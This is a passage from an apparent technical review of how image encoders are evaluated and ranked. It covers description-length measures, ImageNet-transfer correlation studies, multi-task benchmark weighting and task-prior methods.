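The comparison also changed both the readout and the number of labels. The linear score came from a linear probe with all the labels, while the low-label score came from an 11-block ResNet trained on the features. Either change, or both, could explain any disagreement between the scores. The experiment is a good reason to measure low-label accuracy directly if that is what the user needs, but it doesn't show that linear probes are useless for predicting it.

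### Excess description length

Surplus description length requires a target, and the most natural one, the lowest loss achievable, is usually unknown. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the loss that the trained model actually reaches on test data:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \, L_{\text{test}}$$

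Here ℓ_i is the loss on the i-th training example just before the model learns from it, so the first term is the description length. L_test is the final model's average test loss. The difference is how many more bits it took to encode the labels while the model was learning than the final model would need for the same number of new examples. An evaluator can compute it from a finite dataset without choosing ε.

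Memorisation does not increase EDL. If the labels are random, with k equally likely values, each label has a code length of log k and the final test loss is also log k, so the expected EDL is zero. Donoway and colleagues suggest using this case to check real measurements.

They designed the measure for a different purpose, though, which is to tell whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. Their theory predicts that when the model already has the ability, EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows. When the model has to learn many separate concepts, EDL per example should first rise, because covering more of them lets more of the learning carry over to test data, and then fall.

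EDL is therefore unsuitable for ranking encoders. In the parity task, a readout that relies on z from the start has nothing left to learn, so its EDL is zero at every n, even though its accuracy never exceeds 90%. The raw bits eventually reach perfect accuracy, with an EDL of 100 bits. The MNIST results show the same problem. At 31,936 labels, the formula gives about 570 nats for the CIFAR features, 1,810 for the pixels and 750 for the VAE (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The VAE's EDL is less than half that of the pixels, although its final loss is higher. EDL could still help explain a score by indicating how much of the task the readout had to learn, but only alongside the final loss.

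### Threshold, readout and task

Rankings can still reverse with a fixed target, depending on which target is chosen. If two falling curves cross, the representation that needs fewer labels to reach a target above the crossing is not the one that needs fewer to reach a target below it. On MNIST, the VAE would rank first at a target of 0.8 because it reaches that target with 60 labels or fewer and the CIFAR features do not. In the parity task, z ranks first at a target of 0.5 bits, but x ranks first at 0.1 bits.

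Sample complexity has the evaluator choose a target performance, which can come from the application, instead of an evaluation set size, which often depends on what data was available. The target can be an accuracy as well as a loss. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an object detector that needs to be right on 80% of frames. For research benchmarks, they suggest training a large model on the raw inputs of the full dataset and using its validation loss as the target loss ε, which ensures that the target is achievable. They also accept that when a user will only have a fixed set of labels, the validation score at that size may be the right measure.

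The code length still depends on the choice of readout, the learning rate and every other training setting. A lower learning rate raises the early losses and lengthens the code even if the final probe is identical. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) reduces this dependence by running many readouts side by side. For each label, the method averages the readouts' predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. It also allows the best readout to change partway through, with a probability that shrinks as the data accumulate. A linear probe can then supply most of the early predictions and a deeper network the later ones.

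Choosing among 100 readouts, with one switch allowed over ImageNet's 1.28 million labels, adds only about 23 nats to the total under the bound, or 0.00002 nats per label. A deep readout's complexity still counts against it, because its poor early predictions raise the total. The total still depends on the n chosen as the end of the loss curve, and it changes somewhat with the order of the examples.

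Li and colleagues applied this measure to six encoders on the 19 datasets of VTAB, which range from ordinary photographs to synthetic scenes. They ranked the encoders on each dataset and averaged the ranks. DINO came first and BYOL second whether the score was linear accuracy, the best accuracy of several deeper readouts, or description length with switching. A supervised ResNet-50 dropped from third under linear accuracy to sixth under description length, but none of the differences among the encoders in third to sixth place was significant.

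The individual curves show that the best way to use an encoder depends on both the task and the number of labels. On ordinary photographs, most encoders did best with a linear readout or one hidden layer. On tasks such as counting objects or judging distance, they mostly did best with two to seven hidden layers. With BYOL features on ImageNet, fine-tuning the encoder only helped after about 800,000 labels. On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images, a network trained from scratch overtook the linear probe after 150,000.

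Even a complete curve describes only one task, and whether accuracy with few labels predicts transfer to others needs its own test. By description length, the masked autoencoder had the worst average rank of the six on VTAB's natural images and the second best on its structured tasks, such as counting and distance. A supervised transformer of the same size was third on the natural images and last on the structured tasks. (By the significance test that Li and colleagues used, the gap between these two encoders is significant on the structured tasks but not on the natural images.)

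## Checking whether a ranking on one task holds on others

To learn whether a ranking on one task holds on others, an evaluator has to rank the same encoders on those tasks and compare the orders. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2019, mostly with ImageNet accuracy as the reference. ImageNet accuracy predicts results well on other tasks that classify photographs of objects, but much less well on tasks that depend on exactly where things are in an image or that use images that look nothing like ImageNet's.

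### From photographs to actions in video

In 2019, Resnick and colleagues compared five frozen encoders:

- ResNet-50, trained with labels on ImageNet,
- AMDIM, a contrastive encoder trained on ImageNet,
- TimeCycle, which learns from video by tracking patches through time and back to where they started,
- CorrFlow, which learns from video by using colour to match points between frames, and
- TSN, trained with labels to recognise actions in video, using motion as well as colour.

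They trained linear probes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They left out TSN because still images have no motion. They then used all five encoders to find where actions start and end in long videos. The videos came from Thumos14, which has 20 kinds of action in YouTube clips, and Gymnastics, a new set of 412 recordings of training sessions and competitions.

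For the video task, a larger network took the frozen features as input and proposed time segments. The score is average recall, which measures how well a given number of proposed segments covers the true actions. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, untrained | Thumos14, 50 proposals | Thumos14, 1,000 | Gymnastics, 50 | Gymnastics, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
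| ResNet-50 | 90.5 | 37.6 | 16.5 | 47.1 | 26.7 | 46.9 |
| AMDIM | 87.7 | 55.4 | 12.4 | 44.4 | 28.9 | 32.8 |
| TimeCycle | 67.2 | 81.3 | 10.1 | 49.5 | 29.4 | 33.9 |
| CorrFlow | 59.7 | 52.0 | 6.0 | 47.9 | 35.1 | 37.8 |
| TSN | | | 37.1 | 64.0 | 25.2 | 38.7 |

With 50 proposals on Gymnastics, the first four encoders rank in the reverse of their CIFAR-10 order. Resnick and colleagues concluded that linear probes on images are inadequate for ranking self-supervised encoders.

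The Thumos14 results weaken that conclusion. With 50 proposals on that dataset, the same four encoders rank in the same order as on CIFAR-10. The self-supervised encoders change order only when the readout can make 500 or more proposals. On Gymnastics, CorrFlow beats TimeCycle, which beats AMDIM, at every number of proposals, but ResNet-50 moves from last to first when the number rises to 1,000. The choice of video dataset and number of proposals therefore affects the ranking about as much as the change from photographs to video.

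The readout changed along with the task. The segment-proposing network was designed for TSN's 400 features per frame, while AMDIM outputs 192,000. Resnick and colleagues therefore trained a small nonlinear network to convert the other encoders' features to 400 numbers, and the table gives scores with this conversion. Without it, AMDIM and TimeCycle never learned the task. CorrFlow did, but its Gymnastics score at 50 proposals was 21.8% without the conversion and 35.1% with it. That 13-point difference is twice CorrFlow's lead over AMDIM. A nonlinear readout might also have changed the order on CIFAR, but they did not test one there.

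An untrained copy of TimeCycle's network beat the trained one by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and by 23 on CIFAR-100 (61.8% to 38.9%), and the result held across several random seeds. Training had made the object categories harder to separate linearly, so the trained encoder's score reflected its architecture more than anything it had learned. The video experiments had no untrained control, so we can't tell from them whether TimeCycle's training helped on video.

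Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that their own ranking is no more conclusive than the accepted one. They suggest comparing encoders by how many labels each needs to transfer successfully.

### Which tasks ImageNet accuracy predicts

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, removed some of these complications by generating their own images. They rendered ten kinds of object, such as chairs and aeroplanes, with control over texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting. They pretrained small networks with four methods and fine-tuned them on four tasks. Their measure of success was the number of labels that pretraining saves,

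$$U(n) = \frac{\hat{n}}{n} - 1$$

where n̂ is the number of labels that a network trained from scratch needs to match the pretrained one at n labels. If 100 labels do the work of 500, U is 4.

On the most varied images, the best method depended on the task. CMC, a contrastive method that matches an image's colour channels, was best for naming objects and judging their orientation. Predicting rotations was best for segmentation (labelling each part of the image with its category), and AMDIM was best for estimating depth. For every method, the saving shrank towards zero as the number of labels grew.

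Linear-probe accuracy predicted these savings poorly, even for classifying objects. AMDIM had the highest linear accuracy on seven of the eight image sets tested, but it saved fewer labels than either CMC or rotation prediction. The rotation encoder's linear accuracy was only 25% to 40%, compared with 73% to 97% for AMDIM.

Newell and Deng describe linear and fine-tuned performance as uncorrelated, which is a strong claim to base on four methods. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) found a clear linear relationship between the two on ImageNet, but its encoders were all SimCLR variants that differed only in depth, width and one architectural detail. A bigger network probably improves both scores, while one training method may do better on linear evaluation and another on fine-tuning. The results are compatible if linear accuracy predicts fine-tuned accuracy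 better within a method than between methods.

A larger comparison came from Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* They tested 13 self-supervised encoders on 40 tasks. All 13 were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, so neither the architecture nor the pretraining images could explain the differences. Ranking the encoders by their published scores gives these correlations with ImageNet accuracy:

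| Task | Rank correlation with ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Recognition with a linear probe, average of 11 datasets | 0.89 |
| Crop diseases, 20 labels per class | 0.86 |
| Object detection, approximate boxes (AP50) | 0.50 |
| Surface normals (which way each surface faces) | 0.46 |
| Object detection, precise boxes (AP) | 0.19 |
| Semantic segmentation | 0.19 |
| Skin lesions, 20 labels per class | −0.16 |

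With 13 encoders, a correlation below about 0.56 could easily be due to chance, so only the first two rows show a reliable relationship. The two detection rows come from the same detectors. AP50 accepts a predicted box that overlaps the true one by half, while AP also averages over stricter thresholds. Requiring more precise boxes weakens the correlation with ImageNet, where position doesn't matter. Classification performance can also fail to follow ImageNet, as it does on skin lesions. Ericsson and colleagues point out that these images have texture but little object-like structure.

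The rankings of individual encoders changed a lot between tasks. DeepCluster-v2, which learns by grouping similar images, was second on ImageNet and first on average recognition accuracy, but eleventh at detection with most of the encoder frozen. SimCLR-v2 was sixth on ImageNet and first at both detection and surface normals. PCL-v1 had the worst average recognition accuracy and the best segmentation score. The segmentation ranking deserves less weight, though, because eight of the 13 encoders scored within half a point of each other.

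*Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines* (Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) tested 30 frozen encoders on 20 tasks. It divided the tasks into four types, by whether they required a prediction for the whole image or for every pixel, and whether that prediction was a category (semantic) or a physical property such as distance or number (structural). ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with performance on the other whole-image semantic tasks. Its correlations with performance on the other three types were weaker and sometimes negative.

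The most negative correlations were for structural tasks on whole images, such as counting the objects in a scene or estimating how a camera has moved. These tasks used nearly the same readout and loss as ImageNet classification, so the readout can't explain the difference. An encoder trained to ignore crops and flips may have discarded the relevant information.

But some of the pattern must come from pretraining data. Kotar and colleagues included encoders pretrained on scenes, action videos and indoor images. An encoder pretrained only on indoor images will probably do worse on ImageNet and better at estimating distances in rooms, whatever its training method. In each of four tests of this effect, the best encoder had been pretrained on images similar to the task's.

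Their comparison of two methods across the same five pretraining datasets avoids this problem. SwAV, a clustering method, beat the contrastive MoCo-v2 on ImageNet and was generally better at classification, but MoCo-v2 was generally better on tasks that require a prediction for each pixel. This division seems to persist in newer encoders, since *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes a single vision encoder as usually excelling at only one or two kinds of task.

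### Evidence in favour of the linear probe

Marks and colleagues give the best evidence that one ImageNet score can be informative. Their 2024 study, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in April 2025, tested 26 ImageNet-pretrained encoders on eleven other datasets. They used the same settings for every encoder, so differences in tuning did not distort the rankings.

One study compared how well different ImageNet tests predict the ranking of encoders on other datasets. The linear probe predicted it best, with a rank correlation of 0.85 averaged over datasets and three readouts (k-NN, linear and fine-tuned), and k-NN was almost level at 0.84. On datasets with new categories of photograph, k-NN accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with linear accuracy on ImageNet and 0.62 with fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet.

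Users who plan to fine-tune need a different test. Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels predicted how well models would perform when fine-tuned on other datasets better than either a linear probe or fine-tuning on all the labels. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most transfer datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them takes a number of steps closer to that of the 10% test.

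They also questioned the belief that generative methods, such as masked autoencoders, learn features that only fine-tuning can use. In their data, every vision transformer did better after fine-tuning than its linear score would suggest, including those trained with discriminative methods, which learn by comparing images. Most generative encoders are transformers, so architecture could account for most of the apparent difference between the two families. The direct evidence comes only from DINO and MoCo v3, the two methods available with both architectures.

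Studies of supervised networks support the same conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews work in which 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other classification datasets, even where their accuracy dropped sharply. It also cites a comparison in which six well-known learning algorithms brought gains similar to those on ImageNet when researchers trained them on a different dataset, ImageNot.

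### What a high average correlation leaves open

Marks and colleagues used eleven datasets, all for classification, and they list the absence of segmentation, detection and depth as a limitation. Their 0.85 is therefore consistent with the 0.89 for recognition in Ericsson and colleagues' results, and doesn't contradict the low figures for other tasks. Three of the eleven datasets also consist of the same iNaturalist photographs, labelled by family, genus and species, so the eleven are not independent tests.

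Even a correlation of 0.85 allows many reversals. If scores are roughly normally distributed, about 17% of pairs will switch order on the second test, which is about 55 of the 325 pairs among 26 encoders. Most of these pairs will be encoders with similar scores, which are the ones a user is likely to be choosing between.

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) give examples of such reversals in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet for 12 self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders and tested them on variants of the dataset.

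| Encoder | ImageNet (%) | New photographs (%) | Art and other renditions (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2 | 59.6 | 20.2 | 21.6 |

The top three keep their order on new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. On sketches, DINO drops from first to eighth and MoCo rises from third to first, leading DINO by 7 points, although DINO had a 0.7-point lead on ImageNet. Marks and colleagues likewise found that rankings were less stable when the style of the images changed than when the categories did. The two studies test slightly different things, though, because Ozbulak and colleagues didn't retrain their classifiers on sketches. Their results therefore also depend on whether a boundary fitted to photographs still works on sketches.

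The problem extends to newer encoders and practical classification tasks. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 vision transformers, including DINOv2 and several trained on captioned images, on nine ecology tasks. These range from identifying fungi to recognising individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in average ecology score, and the rank correlation was 0.55. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but their ecology averages were 41.7 and 36.9.

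Among encoders above 75% on ImageNet, the correlation fell to 0.42 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.65). This is weak evidence that ImageNet scores suddenly stop being useful at 75%, because the interval is wide and correlations shrink when all the scores lie in a narrow range. It does show that the score is of limited help in choosing among good encoders. Stevens estimates that ImageNet scores put about 22% of all pairs of encoders, and 30% of pairs above 75%, in the wrong order. These estimates use a formula suited to Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs, but the reported figures are Spearman correlations. With normally distributed scores, the shares would be nearer 31% and 36%.

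### Testing on a suite of tasks

The usual remedy is to test every encoder on a fixed set of varied tasks. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) introduced VTAB, a set of 19 tasks, and found that many different sets of five gave nearly the same ranking as all 19, as long as the five were varied. Five tasks chosen without looking at a particular pair of models ordered that pair correctly about 95% of the time.

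That result shows that the ranking is stable within VTAB. As Resnick and colleagues observed, all 19 tasks amount to classifying a single image, so the ranking may not extend to detection or video.

Newer suites cover more kinds of output. *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) includes 19 datasets of satellite and aerial images, with tasks such as classifying scenes, outlining floods, estimating the mass of forests and detecting birds. It reports a ranking for each of nine overlapping groups of datasets, called capabilities. The table gives the ranks of five of the 14 encoders, all fine-tuned.

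| Encoder | Core | Classification | Pixel-wise | Detection | Image series over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-V1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge, supervised | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-Large | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| TerraMind-V1 Large | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L, satellite | 10 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

A user who chose by classification results alone would pick a DINOv3 encoder that ranks twelfth on image series. Clay-V1, the overall leader, would look mediocre. Clay-V1's strength on pixel-wise tasks probably comes from dividing images into smaller patches, which preserves fine detail but takes about four times as much computation.

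Even across a suite of tasks, the ranking still depends on the readout. When Simumba and colleagues froze the encoders, more than 20% of pairs of encoders changed order. Replacing the pixel-wise decoder with a linear one also changed the ranking noticeably. *Cryo-Bench* (2026), which covers maps of ice and snow, found even larger changes in rank. When the encoders were fine-tuned instead of frozen, RemoteCLIP fell from third to fifteenth and SatlasNet rose from tenth to third. The fine-tuned ranking used one learning rate for every encoder, and the encoders with the strongest frozen features were the most sensitive to that rate, so better tuning might have reduced the drop. *Cryo-Bench* still describes frozen features as suitable for screening encoders when labels will be few.

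Thorough testing takes a lot of compute. The GEO-Bench-2 protocol allows up to 16 training runs per dataset to choose settings and then requires five more for the final score, or up to 399 runs per encoder across all 19 datasets. *IRIS* (2026) uses less by keeping encoders frozen and training small linear readouts for nine tasks, including detection, depth and human pose. This isolates the encoder's contribution better, but it can underrate an encoder whose spatial information a linear readout can't extract.

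### How the choice and weighting of tasks move the ranking

Small changes to the choice of tasks in a suite can change which model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) demonstrated this with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks on which 55 models had scores. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first.

Combining the scores raises the same difficulty. An overall score is a weighted sum,

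$$S_A = \sum_j w_j Y_{Aj}$$

where Y_Aj is encoder A's score on task j and the weights w_j add up to 1. Taking a plain average is also a choice of weights. The results from Ericsson and colleagues provide an example:

| Encoder | Recognition, average of 11 datasets | Detection (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster-v2 | 78.92 | 50.05 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 75.07 | 54.95 |

DeepCluster-v2 beats SimCLR-v2 by 76.5 to 73.4 when all 12 datasets count equally, but SimCLR-v2 leads by 65.0 to 64.5 when recognition and detection each get half the weight. SimCLR-v2 takes the lead once detection's weight passes 44%.

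Rescaling the scores moves that point. Recognition averages for the 13 encoders span 22 points, but detection scores span only 5, so a plain average gives detection little influence. If each column is rescaled so that the worst encoder scores 0 and the best scores 1, the lead changes at a weight of only 16%. Simumba and colleagues rescale this way and ask everyone to reuse their published limits. Otherwise, adding one very bad encoder could widen a dataset's range, reduce that dataset's influence, and reorder encoders whose own results had not changed. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) instead corrects each of nine scores for chance, averages them within two groups, and weights the groups equally, so a task in the smaller group counts for more than one in the larger.

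The mix of datasets in a suite can also implicitly weight its overall ranking toward some tasks. Of the 12 datasets in GEO-Bench-2's Core ranking, eight are pixel-wise, two are classification and two are detection. This helps explain how Clay-V1 can rank first overall but ninth at classification. The averaging method may also help Clay-V1. To reduce the effect of outliers, the protocol discards the highest and lowest quarters of each encoder's dataset scores, three at each end, and averages the rest. An encoder could therefore do very badly on both classification datasets with almost no effect on its Core score.

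Adding tasks doesn't always add much evidence. Four of the nine tasks in *IRIS* use photographs from the COCO dataset, so an encoder that suits those photographs gains four times. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the variance of a weighted score:

$$\mathrm{Var}[S_A] = \sum_j w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}[Y_{Aj}] + 2\sum_{j<j'} w_j w_{j'}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Y_{Aj}, Y_{Aj'}]$$

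If an encoder's scores on different tasks tend to rise and fall together, the covariance terms are positive, and treating the tasks as independent understates the uncertainty in the overall score.

The first term shows the effect of small test sets. In one of their examples, two models tie on tasks with 10,000 and 20,000 questions. On a third task with only 200 questions, one model gets 115 right and the other 100. The first model therefore leads by 2.5 points in the plain average, but the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −1 to 6 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200-question task, which has the same weight as each of the other two.

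Longjohn and colleagues applied their methods to the 16 models on a VTAB leaderboard and found that a model with a poor overall rank could rank first when certain tasks were given more weight. They recommend plotting which model leads at each combination of weights and whether its lead exceeds the statistical error. A user for whom detection matters twice as much as classification can then look up the leading model for those weights. Publishing the score for every task also lets readers apply their own weights. Neither step helps with tasks the suite leaves out, which is one reason some researchers have proposed sampling tasks automatically.

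## Averaging over a distribution of tasks

A hand-built suite tests encoders on a short list of tasks, and changing the tasks or their weights can change how the encoders rank. Patel and Balestriero (2025) propose replacing the list with a probability distribution over every way of labelling a set of images. An evaluator can then calculate the mean and variance of an encoder's score over all those labellings without training a probe. Label-free metrics such as RankMe and LiDAR also avoid benchmarks, but they don't specify which tasks their scores apply to. A version of Patel and Balestriero's paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Task Priors*.

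### From a linear probe to pairs of inputs

The method starts from the fact that, for a given encoder, the labels affect a linear probe's lowest possible squared error only by determining which inputs share a label.

Let F hold the features of N inputs, one column per input. Let Y hold their labels, with a 1 in the row of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The probe minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\left\lVert WF + b\mathbf{1}^\top - Y\right\rVert^2$$

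1. For any W, the best b makes the average prediction equal the average label. Using this b has the same effect as subtracting from every row of F and Y its own average. Call the results F_c and Y_c.
2. The remaining problem is ordinary least squares. The predictions WF_c can be any linear combinations of the rows of F_c, so the best ones are the projection of Y_c onto the space those rows span. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space, the projection is Y_cVVᵀ.
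3. By Pythagoras, the squared error is the squared length of Y_c minus the squared length of its projection. The latter is Tr(VᵀYᵀYV), where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (Y can replace Y_c here because each column of V sums to zero.)
4. Reordering the trace, with P = VVᵀ and G = YᵀY, gives

$$\min_{W,b}\ \text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\lVert Y_c\rVert^2 - \mathrm{Tr}(PG)\right)$$

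G_ij is 1 if inputs i and j share a label and 0 otherwise, so G is a graph that joins inputs of the same class. P is a kernel matrix that holds the similarity between every pair of inputs, calculated from the features. Tr(PG) is the sum of the similarities of all the pairs that share a label. The other term is the same for every encoder, so on any one task the encoder with the highest Tr(PG) has the lowest loss.

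In the four-point example with label x2, the squared length of Y_c is 2. Representation A has a Tr(PG) of 2 and therefore a loss of 0. Representation C has a Tr(PG) of 0 and a loss of 0.5, no better than always predicting the average label. The formula gives the loss on the inputs used to fit the probe, not accuracy on new inputs.

### A probability for every graph

Patel and Balestriero then replace the single graph G with a distribution over graphs, which they call a task prior. The evaluator chooses a second kernel matrix, K, usually from the features of some pretrained encoder, and a temperature T above zero. The probability of a graph is

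$$\mu(G) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(GK)}{T}\right)$$

so a graph is more probable if it joins inputs that are similar according to K. Because the trace is a sum over pairs of inputs, its exponential is a product with one factor for each pair, and the edges are independent. An edge between i and j contributes a factor of exp(K_ij/T) if it is present and 1 if it is absent. Its probability is therefore

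$$P(G_{ij}=1) = \sigma(K_{ij}/T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-K_{ij}/T}}$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. If M is the kernel matrix of the encoder under test, its score on a graph is Tr(MG). Since the edges are independent, the mean and variance of this score are simple sums:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Tr}(MG)] = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,\sigma(K_{ij}/T)$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{Tr}(MG)] = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2\,\sigma(K_{ij}/T)\left(1-\sigma(K_{ij}/T)\right)$$

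The temperature controls how closely the graphs follow K. At a very low temperature, an edge is almost certain wherever K is positive and almost impossible wherever K is negative. At a very high temperature, every edge has a probability of one half, and all graphs are equally likely.

### An example with four inputs

Suppose the prior groups inputs 1 and 2 into one pair and inputs 3 and 4 into another. K is 1 within a pair and on the diagonal, and −1 across pairs. With T = 1, the edge probabilities are σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(−1) = 0.269.

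One encoder has the same pairing, so M = K. Eight of the 16 entries are 1 and eight are −1, so the expected score is 8 × 0.731 − 8 × 0.269, or about 3.70. A second encoder pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Half of its positive entries and half of its negative entries fall on probable edges, and the rest fall on improbable ones, so its expected score is 0.

| Pairing in the prior | T | First encoder (1–2, 3–4) | Second encoder (1–3, 2–4) |
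|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4 | 1 | 3.70 | 0 |
| 1–3, 2–4 | 1 | 0 | 3.70 |
| Both kernels added | 1 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 1–2, 3–4 | 0.25 | 7.71 | 0 |
| 1–2, 3–4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0 |

Swapping the prior reverses the ranking, although neither encoder has changed. Adding two kernels is the same as multiplying their distributions, and Patel and Balestriero suggest doing this to combine several encoders in one prior. In this example, the combined prior produces a tie. Raising the temperature shrinks the first encoder's lead towards zero.

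The variance is 3.15 for both encoders in the first row. The formula squares the entries of M, so the result doesn't depend on whether an encoder groups the inputs as the prior does. This variance therefore probably doesn't measure how consistently an encoder performs across tasks.

### Drawing labellings instead of graphs

Most of the graphs in this distribution don't correspond to any classification task. In a real labelling, every input shares a label with itself, and if input 1 shares a label with input 2 and input 2 with input 3, then input 1 shares a label with input 3. Independent edges can break these rules, and fewer than 1% of the graphs in the first row of the table satisfy them.

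Allowing only real labellings with at most two classes puts 98.9% of the probability on the prior's own pairing. The first encoder's expected score rises from 3.70 to 7.93, and the second's from 0 to 0.02. The first encoder still scores higher here, but the closed-form mean is an average over graphs, which can be far from the average over tasks.

To test probes on real labellings, an evaluator needs to sample them. Exact sampling is hard because N inputs have 2^N two-class labellings. (The problem is equivalent to sampling from the Potts model, a physical model of interacting particles.) Patel and Balestriero therefore assign labels one input at a time:

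1. Write K as ZZᵀ, so that each input i has a vector Z_i. If K came from an encoder's features, those features can serve as Z.
2. For each class c, keep a running sum U_c of the vectors already assigned to it.
3. For the next input, calculate Z_i · U_c / T for every class, turn these scores into probabilities with softmax, and draw a class.
4. Add Z_i to that class's sum and move on.

An input's dot product with U_c gives its total similarity to everything in the class, so the input doesn't have to be compared with each earlier one separately. The computation time is proportional to N, compared with N² for the closed-form mean. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the full kernel matrix would have about 1.6 trillion entries.

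The sampler is approximate because it makes each choice without accounting for later inputs and counts each pair once, whereas the trace counts each pair in both orders. In the example at T = 1, the sampler produces the prior's own pairing 61% of the time instead of 98.9%. Its tasks are therefore more varied than the stated temperature implies.

### Results on 33 image models

Patel and Balestriero built their prior from EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, using images from mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. They sampled two-class labellings and trained linear probes on 33 models from timm, a library of pretrained image models. Average accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 90%. Models with higher average accuracy tended to vary less from task to task.

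Part of that second pattern arises because accuracy is bounded. If it always lies between 50% and 100%, a model that averages 75% can have a standard deviation of up to 25 points, while one that averages 95% can't exceed 15. Still, the result shows that the models with the highest average accuracy in this experiment didn't get there by doing very well on some tasks and badly on others.

They also calculated closed-form scores from 8,192 images, using the cosine similarity between centred features for both K and M. The logarithm of the mean score had a correlation of 0.78 with average probe accuracy. For the variances, the correlation was 0.42. If all 33 models were included, the 95% intervals are about 0.60 to 0.89 for the first correlation and 0.09 to 0.67 for the second. The closed-form variances also differed by only about 0.2% across models, so they do little to distinguish the models.

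The mean score is a reasonable quick substitute for training many probes on tasks from this prior. It isn't reliable enough to rank two encoders with similar scores, because a correlation of 0.78 leaves about 40% of the variance in accuracy unexplained.

One likely reason for the gap is that the theorem uses P as its kernel, while the experiments use cosine similarity. P depends only on the space that the features span, so multiplying one feature by 10 doesn't change P, but it does change cosine similarity. In the four-point example with label x2, representation A has a cosine-based score of 4. Multiplying its first feature by 10 lowers that score to 0.08, although a linear probe still solves the task perfectly. Cosine similarity may still be the better guide for a probe with a weight penalty or few labels, because such a probe has trouble using a feature with low variance.

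### How the prior's encoder shapes the result

EfficientNet ranked first in the closed-form comparison, ahead of newer vision transformers, but it also supplied the prior. Patel and Balestriero tested seven encoders both as the source of the prior and as the model being scored, and found that the mean score was generally higher when one encoder supplied both K and M. EfficientNet's first place is therefore poor evidence that it is the most general model. A fairer comparison would take the prior from an encoder that isn't being ranked, or show whether the ranking holds under several priors.

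The correlation with probe accuracy shows that the formula approximates probe results on the sampled tasks. It doesn't show whether those tasks resemble the ones people use encoders for, because the formula and the probe results both used the EfficientNet prior. Testing that would require labels that people had chosen for their own purposes.

Patel and Balestriero describe the goal as average performance over all tasks, "weighted by the probability to encounter each task". An encoder's similarities are a questionable estimate of that probability. If the prior's encoder ignores colour, a labelling that sorts cars by colour gets very little weight, even if a paint manufacturer needs it. In the four-input example, with only real labellings allowed, the task that pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gets about one three-thousandth of the probability, so excelling at it barely raises an encoder's average.

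A related experiment shows how much information a kernel can leave out. *World Modeling through Spectral Alignment* (Molin, Peng and colleagues, October 2026), which Balestriero co-wrote, trained encoders to reproduce a chosen kernel matrix on images of a simulated robot, then used linear probes to recover the state of each object. The table gives R², the share of variance that the probe explains.

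| Source of the kernel | Robot arm | Cube | Drawer | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full physical state | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Depth image | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Robot's own configuration | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Molin and colleagues used the kernels for training, not for evaluation. But the kernel built from the robot's own configuration would presumably make an equally narrow task prior. It would favour encoders that track the arm, and locating the cube would add almost nothing to an encoder's score.

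An evaluator without a suitable encoder can build the prior from augmentations. Patel and Balestriero show that self-supervised training corresponds to a graph that joins only the altered copies of each image, and they propose using that graph as K. This avoids favouring a particular encoder, but K is then 0 for every pair of different photographs, so each edge between them has probability 1/2 before centring. The prior therefore contains no information about which photographs belong together, which most classification tasks depend on.

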